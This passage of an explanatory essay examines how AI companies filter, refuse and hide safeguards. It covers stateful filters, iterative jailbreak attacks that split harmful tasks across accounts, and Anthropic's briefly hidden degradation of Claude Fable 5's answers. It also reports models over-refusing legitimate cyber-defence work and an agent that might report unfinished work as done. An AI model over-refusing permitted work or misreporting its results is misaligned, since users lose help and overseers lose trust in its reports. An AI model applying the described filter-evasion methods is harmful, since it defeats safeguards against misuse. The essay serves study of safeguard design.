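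Resellers already operate on this scale. Anthropic found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese AI companies had used to copy Claude's abilities. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The campaigns weren't attempts to map a safety filter, but a network that size could supply far more than the 1,000 accounts in the example.

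A fixed limit of 50 blocks would also be unworkable for a large business customer. An app that sends 100,000 harmless requests a day would reach the limit daily if the filter blocked 0.05% of them. Anthropic doesn't publish its thresholds for warning business customers.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million account bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Neither total shows how many accounts were probing a filter.

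### Verified access

Verifying users' identities makes accounts harder to replace, and it also lets providers exempt professionals from blocks meant for unverified users. Anthropic runs two such schemes, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. Approved users get models with fewer restrictions in their field.

Verifying professional users could make each remaining block better evidence of a harmful request. Suppose a filter blocks 50 requests, of which one is harmful and 40 come from verifiable professionals. If those 40 are no longer blocked, the harmful share of blocked requests rises from 2% to 10%. The company could then suspend accounts after fewer blocks and affect fewer honest users than it would without verification.

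The drawback is that verified accounts are worth more to thieves. Fraudsters also target special access routes. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters had most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

### Filters that remember earlier queries

A stateful filter can look for queries that resemble earlier ones instead of counting blocks. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built such a filter for an image classifier in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Attackers typically send an image classifier thousands of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do.

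The filter turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. It then measures the average distance between a new picture's list and the 50 closest lists from the same user. If the distance is too small, the company cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order.

A standard attack took about 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, so the attacker would have lost an account about every 51 queries. That is close to the minimum, since the filter needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues designed against their own filter still triggered 97 detections on average.

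Cancelling an account can leak information, because the attacker learns that the filter judged some pictures too similar. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits per account this way. If the company waits to cancel the account until the number of queries reaches the next power of two, such as 64 or 128, the cancellation reveals at most about 4.4 bits. The delay could let the attacker send up to twice as many queries per account.

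A filter that checks each user separately has to start again when the attacker opens a new account. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared each picture with those from all users and rejected every matching query, so changing accounts didn't help. It usually detected an attack within two to six queries, and none of the attacks in the main tests succeeded.

Other researchers later designed attacks to get past stateful image filters. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports that one of these attacks could still beat its newer filter, but only by adding a lot of visible noise to the images.

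### Judging groups of requests

Text is harder to compare because people can ask for the same thing in very different words. Honest chatbot users also often send similar requests. A text filter therefore has to group requests by meaning and then classify each group as harmful or not.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a filter that does this across accounts. They wanted to catch attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and give each part to a different account. The filter works in four steps:

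1. An ordinary classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1.
2. A second program represents the request's meaning as a list of numbers and compares it with the average of each existing group.
3. The request joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the request or its group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the request alongside related ones from other accounts and decides whether to refuse it.

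Suppose the filter refuses any single request that scores 0.8 and reviews a group when its five highest scores add up to 2. Five accounts that each send a request scoring 0.45 would all get an answer if the filter judged them separately. Together they score 2.25, which triggers a review. (These numbers are invented.)

In one simulation with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attacks and refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false positive rate, a filter that judged each conversation separately caught 55%. Brown and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real traffic probably contains far fewer attacks than this simulation did.

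The filter also caught people who were simply trying to get past it. Six testers with full access to its workings attacked it for two months, and they tended to reuse versions of the same request when they switched accounts. Their requests became more likely to trigger a refusal as related requests built up across conversations.

### The November 2026 test

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of filter against two known automated attacks, including the UK institute's. The attacks tried to get 35 harmful requests past the filter, and the only feedback they received was whether it had blocked each query.

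When the filter judged each query alone, the two attacks succeeded for 77% and 80% of the requests. The researchers then grouped the queries. Once a group had five queries, a second language model judged the group as a whole. If that model found the group harmful, the filter blocked every later query that fell into it. The success rates dropped to 0% and 9%.

Grouping works here because once every query is blocked, the attacker learns nothing more from the responses. But attackers who adapted to the grouping succeeded again.

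The percentages count requests that got past the filter, whether or not a model would then have given a harmful answer. Sabolić and colleagues used general-purpose language models with written instructions as filters, so a company's specially trained classifiers might do better.

### What grouping costs

In the November test, grouping raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. Sabolić and colleagues think better instructions for the second model might lower this share, but they didn't test that idea.

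If an attacker's queries are grouped with ordinary questions about a subject, blocking the group affects everyone who asks about that subject later. A student could be refused because of what strangers had sent, and rewording the question might not help.

Stricter thresholds can't remove the problem entirely. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of stateful filters can detect at a given false positive rate. If a filter treats more requests as similar, it detects more attacks but also wrongly flags more honest users.

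A stateful filter also needs a record of what people sent. Li and colleagues' image filter stores fingerprints designed so that nobody can turn them back into pictures. Brown and colleagues' filter has to keep the text of suspicious requests for the language model to read.

Businesses have objected to such records. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule for retaining data from its most capable models for 30 days (The Stack, *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*), which covered even organisations with agreements not to store their data. In September, the company backed away from the rule and announced a system to monitor misuse while giving businesses more privacy (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). The June rule still applies to other subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data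 Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. If each business keeps its own records, comparing requests across businesses may become harder.

Keeping a record of image queries is cheap. Chen and colleagues estimated that a 100-hour record would need only 5.5 gigabytes, costing 14 cents a month, even for a user who sent 1,800 pictures a minute. A longer record gives more protection, because an attacker must wait for old queries to expire to avoid detection. Avoiding 97 detections would take over a year with a 100-hour record but only 97 days with a 24-hour one.

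Brown and colleagues found that, for text, storage grows in proportion to the number of groups. Their filter added almost no delay for about 99% of requests because only the rest went to the language model for review.

### Compared with hiding response levels

The attackers in the November test saw only whether the filter had blocked a query, as they would if a company used uniform refusals. They still succeeded about four times out of five until the researchers added grouping. Against these two attacks, watching the sequence of queries therefore protected the filter much more than hiding response levels did.

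Hiding levels may still make an attack longer. Merging four responses into two cuts the maximum information in each response by half, which doubles the theoretical minimum number of queries. If the actual number also doubled, the attack in the earlier example would use up 2,000 accounts instead of 1,000. Without suspensions or limits, however, hiding levels or randomizing verdicts would only make the attacker spend more time and money on queries.

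The company can also record the full risk score of every request while showing users a single kind of refusal, so hiding levels doesn't make a stateful filter less accurate. But neither hiding levels nor stateful filtering helps much against someone who develops an attack on a different model and sends only the finished request. Chen and colleagues' filter can't detect such an attack because it looks for a sequence of queries, and there isn't one.

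## What users and auditors lose when refusals explain nothing

A company can go further than a uniform refusal and hide that its filter acted at all. Anthropic tried this for one subject in June 2026 and gave it up the next day.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry visibly fell back to a weaker model, as did suspected distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Fable 5 itself still answered requests for help with building frontier language models, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers less useful, for example by changing the prompt or altering the model's internal activations. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, the safety document published with the model, as saying that these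 safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

Anthropic said it restricted this work because it didn't want to speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own, and because its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened roughly 30% of the answers they got. They were probably heavy users, so the real share was probably lower, but still far above 0.03%.

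The launch post listed the three subjects with visible fallbacks and promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred. The fourth subject appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, where critics found it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball calling it "secret sabotage".

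Late on Wednesday, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, flagged requests about frontier AI development now get the same visible treatment as those in the other categories.

### The case for hiding it

Anthropic explained its original choice in a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that making them robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could have a narrower target and very few false positives, so the company could release the model sooner.

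A safeguard that visibly flags requests needs a wide safety margin, which also catches harmless work. If attackers can't see the flags, the company can set the boundary closer to the requests it wants to stop.

Later events partly support this. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might get more false positives. It wrote in the revised system card that it had put robustness and coverage first to launch quickly. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a critical but careful essay, reported getting a fallback while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

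The essay makes a similar case for silence. Attackers who automate their attempts need to know whether each one worked, which is much harder to tell when an answer is only slightly worse than usual. In an invented example, suppose a model normally solves 60% of a set of test tasks, but only 40% when the company has weakened it. Someone who knew both rates would need about 65 tasks to tell which version they had with a 5% chance of error, but only one if the company displayed a notice.

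But an honest researcher who wants to know whether the safeguard has affected their work also needs those 65 tasks. A large AI company can afford to run such tests, while a graduate student probably can't, and may not even suspect a problem. Commenters on the essay disagreed about how quickly a determined rival would learn to recognise weakened answers. One thought it would take a few hours, while another doubted it would be easy for someone who had never seen the model at full strength. Neither had evidence. On either view, the people least able to detect the safeguard include many it wasn't meant for.

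Another question in the essay is why, if silence is safer, Anthropic didn't use it for cybersecurity, where a successful attack might do more harm. The company's wish to release the model quickly doesn't explain the difference, since that wish applied to all the safeguards.

### The cost of an error nobody can see

A user who can tell that a filter wrongly flagged their request can report the error, reword the request or go to another model. If they unknowingly get a weakened answer instead, they may spend days on bad code, or give up a good idea because it seemed not to work.

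Visible errors can also help the company improve its filter. Understanding AI reported that "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch but got a normal answer soon afterwards. Even without complaints, Anthropic could find some hidden errors by having staff check a sample of flagged requests, but outsiders couldn't verify that it had. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* warns that a hidden safeguard could also grow in scope without outsiders noticing, because users couldn't distinguish it from a general decline in the model.

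Hidden safeguards also make people doubt answers that the company never touched. Suppose Fable 5 gave poor answers to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons, and the safeguard spoiled another 0.03%. Only about one poor answer in 170 would be due to the safeguard, but users couldn't tell which one. The essay describes conversations with many of its author's friends who do AI safety research. Almost none could work out whether their projects would trigger the safeguard, so they were extremely hesitant to use the model.

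Outside testers would have had a similar problem. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5, the same model with stricter filters, scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a filter triggered and Opus 4.8 took over. Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% by itself, so the fallbacks are a plausible reason for Fable 5's lower score. If the filter had silently weakened Fable 5 instead, an independent tester would have recorded a lower score without knowing why.

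### Which refusals people prefer

Most refusals are at least visible, and companies can choose how much to say in them. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of response in an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant asked simulated chatbots eight questions, with an assigned motive for each. For example, someone asking how vaccines work might play a medical student or a person writing a speech full of false claims about vaccines. Participants then rated the responses on scales from 1 to 7.

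The table shows the average ratings estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial answer | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

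Explaining a refusal made it seem much more transparent but only slightly more helpful. The motive people were assigned had little effect on their ratings, and they wanted an answer even when they were playing someone with bad intentions.

The high rating for partial answers should be interpreted cautiously, because the answers gave no sign that information was being withheld. Zheng and colleagues describe them as deliberately vague and as creating "an illusion of compliance". Participants still rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. People can't take hidden omissions into account, so they could easily give high satisfaction ratings to the kind of concealment that caused the outcry in June 2026. The study didn't test how people felt after learning that a chatbot had withheld something.

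The experiment also used mild questions, such as one about the benefits of a balanced diet, so a refusal may have seemed especially absurd. Participants saw only one response to each question and could not try again.

### Partial answers that admit their limits

OpenAI has trained models to give partial help more openly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending mainly on what the user seemed to want. The newer method judges the answer instead. During training, each answer gets a score for helpfulness, h, and one for safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

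r = h × s

A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. As an invented example, suppose a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a general answer with useful alternatives scores 1 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the general answer. An explained refusal can also score well for helpfulness if it points the user to something safe.

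To isolate the effect of the method, the researchers trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Outside reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's more helpful in 30%.

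The method also seems to make the remaining mistakes less serious. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for the older model o3. The models differ in many other ways, so the method may not explain the whole difference. In the matched comparison, safety fell slightly for openly malicious prompts about wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

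In the paper's main example, GPT-5 declines to give technical details for setting off fireworks, says why, and recommends manufacturers' data sheets and professional standards. The user can see what is missing and where else to look. But partial answers can still leak harmful content, and the tests didn't include attackers who combine many partial answers. Safe completions don't help when a separate filter blocks the request before the model can answer.

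### Wrongly refused defenders

Unexplained refusals hurt users most when they are in a hurry. *Defensive Refusal Bias* analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students protect live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

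The models most often refused some of the most important work: 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. The figures include vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional, so they overstate how often students got a flat refusal. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

A student whose request is refused might try again and explain that they have permission. In this study, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention from refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate fell, so harder requests do not fully explain the difference. Attackers often claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to distrust such claims. An honest user who isn't told the reason for a refusal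 can easily make a change that increases the chance of another.

An AI agent that defends a network has even fewer options after a refusal than a person, who can ask a colleague or do the task by hand. According to the study, an agent might leave a system exposed and still report that the work was finished.

### Whether explanations improve behaviour

Social media companies have much longer experience with explaining decisions. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019, summarised in the forum thread *Transparency in moderation really matters*) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who got an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. A related survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019), found that people who got explanations more often considered the removal fair and were more willing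 to post again.

Explanations may affect other readers too. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) followed 5.9 million users of two Reddit communities and found that people who saw explanations given to others became more active than similar users who hadn't.

These studies were observational, so the people who got explanations may have differed from those who didn't. Removal also has an effect by itself. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that Facebook users broke fewer rules after an automated system deleted one of their comments. The study compared comments that scored just above the system's threshold with comments that scored just below it. The two groups were nearly alike except that the system acted on one of them, so this is fairly good evidence of cause and effect. Outside researchers can't do this kind of study unless the company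 gives them access to the scores.

*Who, Why, and How* (2026) looks at why results vary, using 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. It criticises earlier research for treating moderation as one uniform intervention, and considers who moderated, which rule the user broke and how the message was worded.

Even strong evidence from Reddit wouldn't settle the question for safety filters. Many people break a community's rules by accident, for example by posting in the wrong format, and will gladly follow a rule once they know it, but someone who wants help with a weapon won't. Counting later removals also doesn't show whether a user has stopped breaking the rules or has learned to avoid detection.

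### Testing YouTube word by word

In 2019, three groups of YouTube creators ran a test that helped people both scrutinize YouTube's ad restrictions and avoid them. YouTube automatically decides which videos may carry ads, and creators see the decision for each of their videos. According to Tubefilter (2019), the groups uploaded very short videos with no meaningful content and changed only the title. Boing Boing's *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said* (2019) reports that they tested 15,296 words this way.

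The Daily Dot's *YouTubers expose how keywords like ‘gay’ and ‘lesbian’ lead to demonetization* reports that videos with "gay" or "lesbian" in their titles lost their ads, and that replacing those words with "happy" restored them. YouTube denied penalising people for using such terms. The creators warned against reading their results as a list of banned words, and the test was unusual because the video was almost empty, which left the classifier little except the title to analyse. Still, the test gave the public specific evidence to argue about.

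The same list told creators which words to avoid if they wanted to keep their income. Whether that counts as evasion depends on the video. The label is equally useful to a creator who renames a harmless video to get around a false positive and to one who renames an unsuitable video to get around a correct decision.

Journalists have used similar methods. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) describes an outside investigation of the terms that Google blocked when advertisers looked for videos. Tests like these need many queries and visible differences between responses, as do attacks. A stateful filter that suspended accounts for thousands of similar queries would probably have stopped the creators' test early. Companies that use such filters could exempt approved auditors, but then they would choose who may examine them.

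Auditors also need a standard for judging decisions. The security company Irregular found three leading models that refused one request but accepted another that asked for the same actions for a different stated purpose. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes judging cybersecurity requests by their technical content. Experts would rate each request as low, moderate or high on five measures, including the possible harm and the benefit to defenders. A strict policy might allow only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. An auditor could then check whether a refusal followed the policy without guessing the user's motives. However, the ratings still depend on expert judgement, and the framework considers each request alone, so it can miss a harmful task split across several requests.

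### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to reasons from hosting services, which store information that users provide. It applies when a service removes, hides or demotes a user's content, restricts payments for it, or suspends the user's account, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The service must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which law or term it applied, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must do this even for demotions the user would not otherwise notice. The article also covers decisions like YouTube's about ads, although it did not exist in 2019.

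The article exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", mainly spam, so that services don't have to teach spammers how their filters work. But the service decides what is spam before it decides whether to explain, so an honest business that looks like a spammer may get no reasons. The exception also suits spam better than weapons, because spammers can be identified partly by how much they send, while a person who wants dangerous instructions may need only one answer.

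Article 17 probably doesn't cover ordinary chatbot refusals. It applies to restrictions on information the user provided, but a refusal usually leaves the user's message in place and withholds text the model would have written. The law is also unsettled on when a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Article 17 is more likely to apply if the company removes a conversation that a user published on its site, or closes an account because of stored material.

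The same law requires most online platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. Researchers can use the database to compare how platforms moderate content. Chatbot companies could publish similar records of refusals, giving the date, the category and the type of filter but not the request.

### Between silence and full explanation

Naming a refusal's category but not its trigger, as Fable 5's API usually does, is the compromise that sacrifices the least. A biologist then knows to apply for verified access or use another tool. An attacker learns something from the label, but usually little that they couldn't guess from the subject of their own request. Honest users may still struggle to find the trigger, because it may be in a file or search result they haven't read. Pointing to that source would help them much more, but it would also help an attacker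 narrow down what to change.

*FORK* showed that a guardrail for an AI agent can sometimes explain more by referring to an honest user's original request, but a chatbot company can rarely do this.

Appeals provide explanations more slowly. An attacker who has to wait a day for each decision can't use appeals to run thousands of quick tests, while an honest user may eventually get an answer. Appeals also give the company likely false positives to study. Anthropic reversed about one account ban for every ten appeals in the first half of 2026, which suggests that appeals are worth having. But an appeal of a single refusal is often decided too late to help, for example when a student is defending a network during an attack.

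The company could give verified users fuller reasons immediately, because it knows who they are and can withdraw their access if they misuse it. This would suit a hospital laboratory or an established security firm, but independent researchers and students may find it hard to qualify. An attacker who took over a verified account would also get the explanations.

If a safeguard had to stay hidden, a company could at least tell each customer once a month how many answers it had weakened, without saying which ones. A customer with a count of zero could stop worrying, and one with a high count could complain or move its work elsewhere. An attacker would get one number a month instead of a verdict on every query. But customers would still rely on weakened answers for up to a month before they found out.
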